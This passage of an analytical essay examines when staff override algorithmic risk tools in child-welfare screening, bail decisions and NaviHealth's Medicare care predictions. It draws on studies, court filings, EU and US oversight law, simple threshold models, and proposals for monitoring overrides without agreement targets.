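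I would not put much weight on the exact sizes, and neither should an agency planning its own tool.

The main regressions use only 6,845 of the observations. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48 per cent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average score was the same. Earlier timestamps are too unreliable to separate morning meetings from afternoon ones, so it is hard to say how much of that difference already existed.

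Rittenhouse and colleagues compared nearly 80,000 discretionary referrals in Allegheny County from before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points. False negatives fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children, and unsubstantiated investigations fell by 18 per cent for both groups.

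This is compatible with the finding that staff reduced the tool's disparities if staff and the tool together produce smaller disparities than either does alone. Stapleton and colleagues compare staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with staff before the tool was introduced.

The second result is a reason to be cautious about encouraging more overrides. The gap narrowed most, by 6.0 points, among the highest-scoring referrals, where the default applies. The overall improvement partly faded in later years, but the improvement among these referrals lasted. If the default caused it, making the default easier to override could widen the gap again. An agency that does so should check whether staff override equally often for Black and white families with similar referrals.

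A trial in a Colorado county other than Douglas comes closest to testing disagreement itself. The trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), covered 4,681 children and randomised whether the team discussing each family could see a score. The tool had no default, and its model did not use the current allegation. Children whose teams could see the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury. That estimate is fairly imprecise on its own ($p = 0.068$), but an index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell ($p = 0.046$).

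The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Some children scored 20, the maximum, and the team still screened them out. These children went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when the team had not seen the score, but only about 0.1 above when it had. So when teams saw a 20 and decided not to investigate, the children mostly turned out to be at ordinary risk. The difference is again imprecise ($p = 0.07$), but it suggests that forcing teams to investigate every child who scored 20 would have gained little.

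Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the tool's scores alone had determined which children were investigated. They selected the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, about the same share that staff investigated. Where the scores and staff led to the same decision, the outcome was known. Where staff had investigated a child whose score was too low to be selected, the researchers assumed in the tool's favour that leaving the child alone would have done no harm. Where only the scores would have led to an investigation, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits. Even with the assumption in the tool's favour, using scores alone did no better than staff with the tool, and was about equal only if an investigation had implausibly large benefits. It would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated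 without the tool.

### Why the results differ

In the Colorado trial, staff knew the current allegation, which the model left out. During the Allegheny fault, the screener could see records that the model had failed to read. In both places, staff had useful information that the tool lacked, and they had some idea of what it was missing.

Bail judges have extra information too, but most of them seem to use it badly. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk tools in criminal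 courts, distinguish case facts missing from a tool's data from noise such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Both can feel like insight to the judge. They conclude that there is still little evidence about when overrides help.

An agency therefore learns more from the reason for an override than from the override itself. "The father is in jail and has no contact with the child" is information the model didn't have, and a reviewer can check it. "The mother sounded sincere" might be a real signal, but it is also the kind of impression that the weaker judges may have trusted too much.

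The studies also differ in what they count as a mistake. The law defines a mistake narrowly for bail judges, and researchers can measure it. Screeners have a broader job. Haim and Vaithianathan report that a policy based on scores would have predicted removals better than staff decisions did. Stapleton and colleagues compare this kind of test to judging players at "a game they are not actually playing", since staff were not trying to predict removals.

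Whether a screener was right to disagree with a score depends on the outcome used to judge the decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services dropped the model that predicted further referrals because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A screener who dismissed such a score in 2017 might have been right that the child didn't need an investigation, even if the child was later referred again.

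Averages can also hide differences between workers. If one judge in ten improves on the algorithm, encouraging everyone to override it will mostly encourage judges who don't, while forbidding overrides would lose the tenth judge's improvements. Child welfare offices may have the same spread of ability, but nobody has measured it there in this way, and a hotline with nine screeners would have too few people to measure it easily.

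Workers can override a score upward or downward, and they may be better at one than the other. The Allegheny screeners were very good at noticing when a child's score was too low. They were much worse at noticing when a score was too high, and did so clearly only at the top of the scale. In bail, a judge can override the tool's advice by releasing a defendant or by detaining one, and detention may also appeal to the judge as protection from blame. When both kinds of override are pooled, people who are good at one and poor at the other can look mediocre overall.

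### Weighing the two mistakes

An agency that knew exactly how often its overrides were right would still have to decide whether that was often enough. Suppose supervisors override a high-risk default 50 times in a year and screen the reports out. In 40 cases this spares a family a needless investigation, but in the other 10 a child comes to harm that an investigation would have prevented.

Of the 50 overrides, 40 (80 per cent) correctly avoided a needless investigation and 10 missed a harm. If one missed harm is as bad as $k$ needless investigations, the net benefit is $40 - 10k$, which is positive only when $k$ is less than 4. An agency that thinks a missed harm is ten times as bad as a needless investigation should regard these overrides as a net loss, equivalent to 60 extra needless investigations.

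The same reasoning shows how confident the agency should want a worker to be before overriding the tool. To screen out against a high-risk default, the worker's probability of being right should exceed $k/(1+k)$. To screen in against a low-risk default, where the possible mistakes are reversed, it should exceed $1/(1+k)$.

| Needless investigations as bad as one missed harm ($k$) | Confidence needed to screen out a high-risk case | Confidence needed to screen in a low-risk case |
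|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 20 | 95% | 5% |

An agency with $k = 4$ should be satisfied if only one in four of its low-risk overrides finds a child in danger, but the same success rate would be disastrous for high-risk overrides. Setting the same target success rate for both types therefore makes no sense.

These percentages are the agency's thresholds, and a worker's own threshold may differ. The worker in the earlier example, who had little to lose from following a bad recommendation, needed to be 92 per cent sure before overriding a high-risk default. If the agency's $k$ is 4, it would want an override from anyone who is more than 80 per cent sure, so this worker fails to override when they are between 80 and 92 per cent sure. If $k$ is 20, the agency's threshold is 95 per cent, and the same worker is slightly too willing to override. Whether a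 worker disagrees too little therefore depends on the agency's choice of $k$. The agency should make that choice openly, because otherwise each screener will apply a private value.

The average success rate alone doesn't show whether the agency should want more overrides or fewer. For example, supervisors might have been very confident in 30 of the 50 overrides, of which 28 spared a needless investigation and 2 missed harm. They might have been less sure of the other 20, of which 12 spared a needless investigation and 8 missed harm. With $k = 4$, the confident overrides would produce a net gain of 20 and the doubtful ones a net loss of 20. The total would be zero, but the agency would benefit from keeping the first group and discouraging the second. The audit's question about how sure the worker was would help tell the two groups apart.

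The choice of $k$ also depends on what an investigation achieves. The example counts only harm that an investigation would have prevented. If 10 children came to harm but investigators could have protected only 5 of them, the overrides are worth having if $k$ is below 8. Grimon and Mills suggest that their teams may have considered this, since a child with a long history and a recent investigation can be at high risk and still gain little from another visit. In an agency that always investigates as many families as it can, sparing one family also frees an investigator to visit another family that may need the visit more.

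These estimates are uncertain because they rest on few cases. With 10 missed harms in 50 overrides, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 11 to 33 per cent, so the break-even value of $k$ could be anything from about 2 to 8. An agency that considers a missed harm as bad as 20 needless investigations can already conclude that it has too many overrides of this kind, and one that considers it only as bad as 1 can conclude that they are worthwhile. An agency that settles on 4 or 5 will need several more years of cases, or pooled cases from similar counties, to know whether to encourage or discourage these overrides.

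## Managers' targets and approval rules, and what the law requires

An agency may get much less disagreement with its tool than it wants, because its managers' other rules can make disagreeing burdensome or risky for workers. These rules range from a text box that workers must fill in to the threat of dismissal. Allegheny County's rules are near the mild end. Those at NaviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, were near the other end, according to its former staff. Both organisations have told the public that people, not the tool, make the decisions.

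### From a text box to dismissal

The mildest penalty for overriding the tool is having to write a reason each time. The time this takes counts toward the effort term, $c$, in the threshold formula.

A supervisor's approval can cost more than the time it takes to ask for it. Suppose supervisors approve a fraction $a$ of the overrides that workers propose. The worker makes the effort of proposing every time but gets an override only some of the time, so the threshold becomes

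$$q > \frac{O + c/a}{F + O + v}$$

If supervisors approve half of all proposed overrides, the effort of proposing one counts double. This assumes supervisors are as likely to approve a mistaken override as a correct one. A supervisor who can tell the two apart does less to discourage a worker who is right. Approval can also help the worker, because a supervisor who signs off on an override shares responsibility for it, which lowers $O$.

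Reports on override rates discourage every override, right or wrong, because each one raises a number that somebody will look at. An agreement target limits how high that number can go before the worker has missed the target. Another override may have no consequences for the worker until one exceeds that limit, when the consequences may be serious, depending on the discipline for missing the target.

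The table adds these rules one at a time for a worker who thinks both kinds of mistake equally bad ($F = O = 6$) and gets nothing from a correct override ($v = 0$). The numbers are invented.

| Rule added | Extra cost to the worker | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 |
| Written reason | 1 per proposal | 0.58 |
| Supervisor's approval, given half the time | Effort of proposing counts double | 0.67 |
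| Reports on override rates | 2 per override | 0.83 |
| Agreement target | 2 more per override | 1.00 |
| Discipline for missing the target | 3 more per override | Above 1 |

Once there is a target, this worker never overrides the tool, although no rule forbids it and managers have not disciplined anyone. The order can vary in practice, since a very long form may discourage people more than a monthly report that nobody mentions. The table also spreads the burden of the target evenly, whereas a real target would impose it all at once.

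### Allegheny's monthly meetings

Allegheny County uses the first three of these rules: the text box, the supervisor's sign-off, and a monthly meeting where the county's analytics team discusses how often staff have overridden the high-risk default. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed staff who had attended these meetings or heard about them. The staff did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they sensed that in some months they had exceeded an unstated limit.

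One supervisor described how this affects a decision when a report contains a mild allegation but the family's records raise the score enough to trigger the default. The screener sees no safety concern and asks whether the report has to go forward. The supervisor talks it through with the screener, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some staff said they sometimes went along with the tool against their own judgement because of this kind of pressure. One screener guessed that supervisors who sided with the score over a screener's recommendation might be following directives from the administration.

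Staff also faced pressure to screen reports out, because every report that goes forward makes work for an investigator. One screener thought that if staff always followed the tool, the county would need at least 50 per cent more investigators. The researchers watched a supervisor screen out a report with a score of 13 to avoid burdening investigators. No default applied at that score, so the decision was not counted as an override.

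The county says the tool "does not replace clinical judgment but rather provides additional information". A screener could not tell from this statement what happens after a month with many overrides.

The meetings do not seem to have stopped staff from disagreeing with the tool, since the county still described overrides as regular in 2024. But staff can override often and still hold back the disagreements they are less sure about. Only a few people in one office described agreeing with the tool against their own judgement, but their accounts show that monitoring can lead people to do this even without a target or a threat.

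### NaviHealth's 1 per cent

NaviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital, on behalf of Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are the private alternative to Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in May 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares each patient with 6 million earlier patients and predicts how many days of nursing-home rehabilitation the patient will need.

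The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints a 2023 series about the tool by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site. They obtained internal documents that set performance goals for case managers, the nurses and therapists who follow patients through their stay. In 2022 the goal was to keep stays within 3 per cent of the length the tool predicted, and in 2023 the margin was cut to less than 1 per cent. The target in effect made ending the stay on the predicted day the default.

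Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filings on her caseload. Her dismissal therefore can't be attributed to the target alone. The other two former employees interviewed for the article were anonymous.

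The pressure seems to have begun before the target reached 1 per cent. Former staff said that managers asked whether people who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining. In 2021 staff in at least two states complained that physicians were cutting off patients whom case managers had marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of these physicians "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A case manager who hears this learns that the chance of approval, $a$, is low however good the reasons are.

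Supervisors could also fault case managers when patients appealed a decision to stop payment. An appeal usually added several days to the stay, and managers tracked how many appeals each case manager had. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that she had too many and asking whether she had found out why patients were appealing.

UnitedHealth denies that it gave employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. NaviHealth's spokesperson said that the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that if a case manager missed it, supervisors would only look more closely at the reasons. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. It says that the company's roughly 2,000 case managers, whom it calls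 care coordinators, may approve coverage but not deny it, and that only its physicians, about 122 in number, can issue a denial, after reviewing the patient's records.

The company and its former staff may both be right about who decides. If case managers can approve more days but not refuse them, a target for length of stay penalises the only decision they can make alone. Cases they do not approve go to a physician, who signs any denial, even if the target determined which cases the physician saw. The two accounts differ on how much freedom case managers had. Former staff said they had to request extensions and that physicians refused most of them.

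On 8 November 2023 NaviHealth managers told the staff who handled requests for admission to rehabilitation that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters". Until then, these staff had to pass certain cases straight to a physician, such as those of most permanent nursing home residents. Employees said the physicians usually refused the requests. The company said an internal review had prompted the change, not the growing federal scrutiny of insurers. The change applied to admissions, and Ross and Herman did not report that the company had dropped its 1 per cent target for the length of stays.

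### Twenty patients

Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. That makes 340 predicted days, so a 1 per cent limit allows 3.4 extra days. If 19 patients leave on time and one needs four more days, the case manager misses the target unless another patient leaves a day early. The 2022 limit of 3 per cent would have allowed 10.2 extra days, enough for two such patients but not three.

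The example uses the total because NaviHealth did. The goals document called for a variance of "<1% overall", and Ross and Herman explain that ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay no more than 101 days. For a single patient, 1 per cent of 17 days is about four hours, and no nursing home could plan a stay that precisely. The company is therefore right that the target was not a limit for each patient. But under a limit on the total, extra days for one patient leave fewer for the others. A four-day extension is easier to grant in a month when other patients have gone home early than when the total is at its limit, even if the patient's needs are the same.

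The 2023 goal also counted short stays, where a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home, so a patient's relapse could help a case manager meet the target. If one patient goes back to hospital after 5 of the 17 predicted days, the total falls by 12 days, which offsets three four-day extensions.

Case managers can also exceed the limit by chance. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary independently around them with a standard deviation of 5 days. The total for 20 patients has a standard deviation of about 22 days ($5\sqrt{20}$), so a case manager who gives every patient exactly the right number of days will exceed the 3.4-day limit about 44 per cent of the time. With 200 patients, this falls only to 32 per cent. With 100,000 patients, the limit is 17,000 days and the standard deviation is about 1,600, so the company would almost never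 exceed the limit by chance.

A 1 per cent band is therefore a sensible way to check whether a tool's predictions are right on average across a company. But if the band is a target for one caseworker with 20 or 30 patients, meeting it depends mostly on luck, unless the caseworker starts to shorten stays.

### The Senate inquiry and the lawsuit

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began investigating Medicare Advantage insurers in May 2023. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by its majority staff, found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities, the kind of nursing home where the tool predicts stays, was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

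These figures cover requests for advance approval, so they don't measure how many stays ended early because of a target. They also don't measure how often reviewers held back their own views. The Senate staff called the data troubling regardless of whether the technology or human discretion was responsible.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. A widely shared claim puts the tool's error rate at 90 per cent. As Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, the complaint bases this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to all denials.

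The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims, and the families argue that the company used the algorithm instead, which makes staff incentives relevant as evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of the case managers and physicians who make recommendations about this care. The documents go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth's plans used the tool, so the families can look for changes in how the company treated its staff. The magistrate judge refused to make UnitedHealth hand over the disciplinary records of all NaviHealth employees.

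The order leaves open, for now, whether the tool decided coverage. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies the main allegations and argues that the case should not become a class action. The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set 6 December 2027 as the approximate date by which the case should be ready for trial. The personnel documents may eventually show whether managers punished people for missing the target. Three former employees cannot establish this for a workforce of 2,000.

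### What the law requires

Most of the main European and American rules on human oversight require that staff be able to override a tool, but do not protect staff who do so.

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the makers and the users of "high-risk" systems, which include tools public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output, and can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

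Article 14 covers what the system allows people to do, so a tool with a working override button could satisfy the part about overriding even in an office where everyone is afraid to use it. Article 26 is more relevant, because it is hard to argue that caseworkers have "authority" to override if managers discipline them for doing so too often. But the article doesn't mention appraisals, targets or discipline, so a caseworker would have to persuade a regulator or court that the words "authority" and "support" include protection from being penalised for overriding.

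Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as public benefits. Anyone relying on either article should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their tool.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. European data protection authorities have advised that a decision still falls under this rule if the human check is only a token one, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

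In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

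Neither Article 22 nor the SCHUFA judgment bars an employer from penalising caseworkers who disagree with a score, but both give the employer a reason to be careful. The more a penalty discourages disagreement, the more the score looks like the real decision. This is an inference from a case about one company selling scores to another, and courts may treat an agency's own tool differently. A high agreement rate would not prove that the score is the real decision, since staff may agree with a good tool after thinking about each case. An audit of prior views, like the one in the invented County A, would be better evidence.

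In the United States, the Medicare agency told insurers in April 2023 that from 2024 they must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, rather than on an algorithm that ignores them. It later told Ross and Herman that a predicted length of stay "alone" cannot justify ending care, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. These requirements cover the grounds for a denial but not how an insurer appraises its staff. An insurer could formally comply by having a clinician reassess every patient, yet still give that clinician a lower rating when patients stay long.

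In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge ruled that nursing home patients are entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that blanket rules cannot replace it. Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, argues that a performance goal tied to predicted days is such a rule. NaviHealth replies that its physicians assess each patient individually.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to train staff who use AI with a major effect on people's rights or safety, and to provide suitable human oversight. It does not bar agencies from counting or penalising overrides, and it does not bind counties or private insurers. The Senate staff came closest to addressing the pressure on workers, though their recommendation is not law. They warned that nurses and doctors may feel pushed to "rubber-stamp" an algorithm's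 recommendations, and recommended stronger rules to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing reviewers.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. In his view, requiring oversight makes a flawed tool look safe and lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to the frontline worker. Before adopting an algorithm, Green would make agencies justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

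Bail judges mostly did worse when they overrode the algorithm, which supports Green's view of human ability. The results from Allegheny and Colorado are evidence against it. Allegheny screeners kept investigating children with falsely low scores, and those families would have lost that protection if no person had been involved. In the Colorado trial, teams with a score did at least as well as the score would have done alone. Green could fairly answer that staff in both places had useful information of their own, and that the rules he criticises don't require staff to have it.

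His point about legitimacy is harder to answer. UnitedHealth's defence rests on the physicians who sign its denials. An Allegheny supervisor and a NaviHealth case manager could both formally disagree with the tool, so a law that requires only that staff be able to disagree would treat the two workplaces the same. A regulator could ask for evidence of what happens when staff disagree, including how often they drop an objection they still hold and what managers do to staff who persist. That would be close to Green's remedy without giving up on human judgement.

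### Monitoring without a target

Managers have good reasons to watch overrides. One is consistency, since a family's chance of an investigation shouldn't depend on who answers the phone. An Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that decisions had become a little more consistent since the county adopted the tool. Watching overrides can also reveal bias, because only someone who looks at many decisions together will notice if staff override the default more readily for white families than for similar Black families. Another screener valued the score as a check on reactions to things like a dirty house, which might reflect cultural differences more than danger.

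Managers also worry that staff will ignore the tool. In 2018 a deputy director in Allegheny complained that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation rather than the child's risk a year or two later, which the model was meant to predict. NaviHealth had a similar argument for having staff follow its tool, because nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and most patients would rather be at home.

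Managers can serve all of these purposes without rewarding staff for agreeing with the tool. To find out whether staff ignore the tool, managers can log whether they opened the score before deciding. A count of overrides cannot distinguish staff who did not use the tool from those who used it and disagreed. To measure consistency, managers can give several screeners the same anonymised referral and compare the answers. To look for bias, they can compare override rates for similar families across the whole office.

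Managers can then take agreement rates out of appraisals and pay, and drop any target that has the same effect, such as NaviHealth's. They still need to correct workers who override carelessly, but on the basis of cases that somebody has read. The hardest part may be persuading the finance department, because an insurer that drops a length-of-stay target gives up a simple way to control costs. The insurer could still track average stays by region or type of illness, where chance matters less and no individual's job depends on the result.

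Reviews should cover agreements as well as overrides. In County A, screeners first disagreed with the tool in 60 of 400 high-score referrals, and the county overrode the default in 12. If reviewers read only those 12, a screener who disagrees with the tool can avoid review by accepting the default. Reading all 60 would prevent this. Reviewers should also read a random 40 of the 340 referrals where the screener agreed with the tool from the start. The files should omit the score and the final decision, so that reviewers don't start by presuming either was right. Like the audit's interviewers, the reviewers should be outside the management line.

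A screener could still avoid most reviews by entering the expected default as a first view. The 40 extra referrals limit this benefit by giving every such case about a 12 per cent chance of review. A county that does not record first views must sample from all 388 agreements, and a random 50 of these would include, on average, only about three of the 22 in which the screener had agreed against their own judgement.

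Managers should also publish what the monitoring is for. Allegheny's staff did not know whether there was a limit, so they had to guess at one. A short notice could state what the analytics team counts, who sees the figures, whether the figures identify individuals, and what happens when a rate is unusually high or low. If there is no limit, the notice should state that. Kawakami and colleagues suggest designing measures of decision quality with the workers, who are well placed to notice when a measure will encourage the wrong behaviour.

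A notice will help only if managers act in line with it. After NaviHealth relaxed its admission rules in November 2023, one employee said that managers had asked staff to enter each approval for a nursing home resident in a spreadsheet. The company's spokesperson said she was unaware of any such instruction. The employee refused, objecting that managers could not offer staff more freedom and then "turn around and want to watch everything". By the employee's account, the spreadsheet was only for approvals, so someone who passed a resident's case to a physician instead would have had nothing to enter.

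## Blame when a decision turns out badly

Even if managers dropped every target and stopped counting overrides, a call screener would still have a reason to follow the tool. When a child is badly hurt after staff closed a report, somebody will ask who decided to close it. A screener who followed a low-risk default can point to the score and the county's policy, but one who overrode a high-risk default can point only to their own judgement, and the record shows they were warned.

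Some mistakes are also much easier to see than others. In *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) points out that everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, whereas a needless detention stays hidden. A needless child welfare investigation can be noticed, because the investigator finds nothing wrong, but that result is ordinary and unlikely to cause a scandal.

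| Default | What the worker does | Possible mistake | Do others notice it? | Can the worker point to the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen in | Follows it | Needless investigation | Rarely | Yes |
| Screen in | Overrides it | Child harmed after a screen-out | Often | No |
| Screen out | Follows it | Child harmed after a screen-out | Often | Yes |
| Screen out | Overrides it | Needless investigation | Rarely | No |

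Being able to blame the tool does little to protect a worker when nobody will notice the mistake. It matters most when a worker screens out a report. A low-risk default should make that decision safer for the worker, and a high-risk default should make it more dangerous. The best evidence comes from bail, where a judge who releases a defendant takes the same kind of risk as a screener who closes a report.

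### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Most places introduce a score and a recommendation together, so nobody can tell which one changed decisions. Kentucky already had the score when its legislature added a recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies how judges responded to that addition.

Court staff scored each defendant from 0 to 24 by adding up points for 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case counted for 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction for 1. An officer described the case to a judge by phone within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail. The officer could say whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above), but did not give the score. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to go home.

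A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the risk scoring unchanged. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give the officer a reason, such as "flight risk". The recommendation applied to 90 per cent of cases, whereas judges had been granting release without money bail in 32 per cent.

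If a recommendation matters only for the information it carries, this one should have changed nothing, because judges could already hear the risk level. If it makes a mistake less costly to the judge, lenient decisions should become more common wherever it applies. In Albright's model, requiring money costs the judge $P_dC_d$, which is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Release without money costs $P_mC_m$, the chance of a missed court date or new arrest multiplied by the blame for it. The judge requires money when

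$$P_mC_m > P_dC_d$$

Suppose that $P_dC_d$ is 1 and $C_m$ is 10 (both invented values). The judge then releases anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 10 per cent. If the recommendation lets the judge pass some of the blame to the legislature, so that $C_m$ falls to 8, the limit rises to 12.5 per cent. The judge now also releases defendants whose chance of misconduct is between 10 and 12.5 per cent, although the judge's view of their risk has not changed.

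After the law, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31 per cent. That increase is relative to high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation before or after the law.

Albright then compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, since those who score 13 and 14 are nearly the same. After the law, those just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, so it grew by 6.2 points. Since 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, this is an increase of about 40 per cent in the chance of getting it.

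There was one complication. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or an increase of 30 to 40 per cent. (Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gave 40 per cent.)

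These figures show that the recommendation had an effect of its own, but the reason is less certain because Albright observed bail decisions, not blame. Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature rather than concern for their reputations. Others may have wanted to avoid giving even a brief explanation. The recommendation may also have been informative. Judges knew that a defendant was at "moderate" risk but not what chance of misconduct that meant, and a law recommending release would suggest that the chance was fairly low.

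One result counts against that last explanation. Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 per cent. Judges would have known that these people were low-risk without the statute. The idea of cover also has some anecdotal support. Albright cites reporting that judges in New York routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

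A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The reform could affect first bail decisions without changing incarceration rates much, because some defendants pay their bail and judges can revise it later.

### Judges facing re-election

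If judges follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame, they should follow them more closely when blame would harm them more. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, using bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Their data cover 38,953 hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017 (appendix). The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of cases, and judges released about two-thirds of those defendants anyway.

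Judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain just before the vote, and went back to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Releasing someone who then committed a crime would have harmed them more in the period before the vote. The algorithm had not become more accurate, so the judges had no new reason to trust it.

These judges might have detained more high-risk defendants before an election even without an algorithm, and the study has no comparison group of judges without one. The effect on misconduct is easier to interpret. Extra detentions should reduce misconduct, because people in jail can't miss court, but misconduct changed little. The higher agreement rate was therefore not a sign of better decisions.

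### Using the score when it helps

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts in 2022 and 2023, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Judges described release as the dangerous choice. In one county, they had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that could put them in the next day's paper. They faced no similar scrutiny for detaining someone who turned out to be harmless.

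One judge admitted to citing the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do", which was to release the defendant. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When the score didn't suit them, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief reason. In one hearing, a judge detained a man with a low score because he had carried an extended ammunition magazine, which the tool did not take into account.

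Judges in these courts could therefore deflect blame by citing a score that supported their decision, and dismiss a score that didn't. Esthappan concludes that risk scores widen judges' discretion for this reason. Judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score, so fear of blame should discourage lenient overrides much more than cautious ones.

Caseworkers may be less timid than this suggests, since Allegheny's supervisors often overrode the high-risk default. They aren't elected, and they are also under pressure to spare investigators unnecessary work.

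### When a prediction takes away an excuse

A score can also expose workers to blame they would otherwise have escaped. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in the public employment service of Fribourg, a Swiss canton. The service had a model that predicted how long each newly registered jobseeker would stay out of work. It wanted caseworkers to spot people at risk of long unemployment and give them more help early. The prediction came without a recommended action.

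After a first meeting, the caseworker recorded some facts about the jobseeker and estimated how long the person would take to find work. The software then showed the model's prediction in a random half of cases. The experiment covered 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers, and each caseworker had some cases with a prediction and some without.

Seeing a prediction of 90 days or less made caseworkers about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within 30 days. There was no such increase for people with longer predictions, even though the service had meant to help them. The jobseekers who got the extra attention found work sooner, and their later earnings were no lower.

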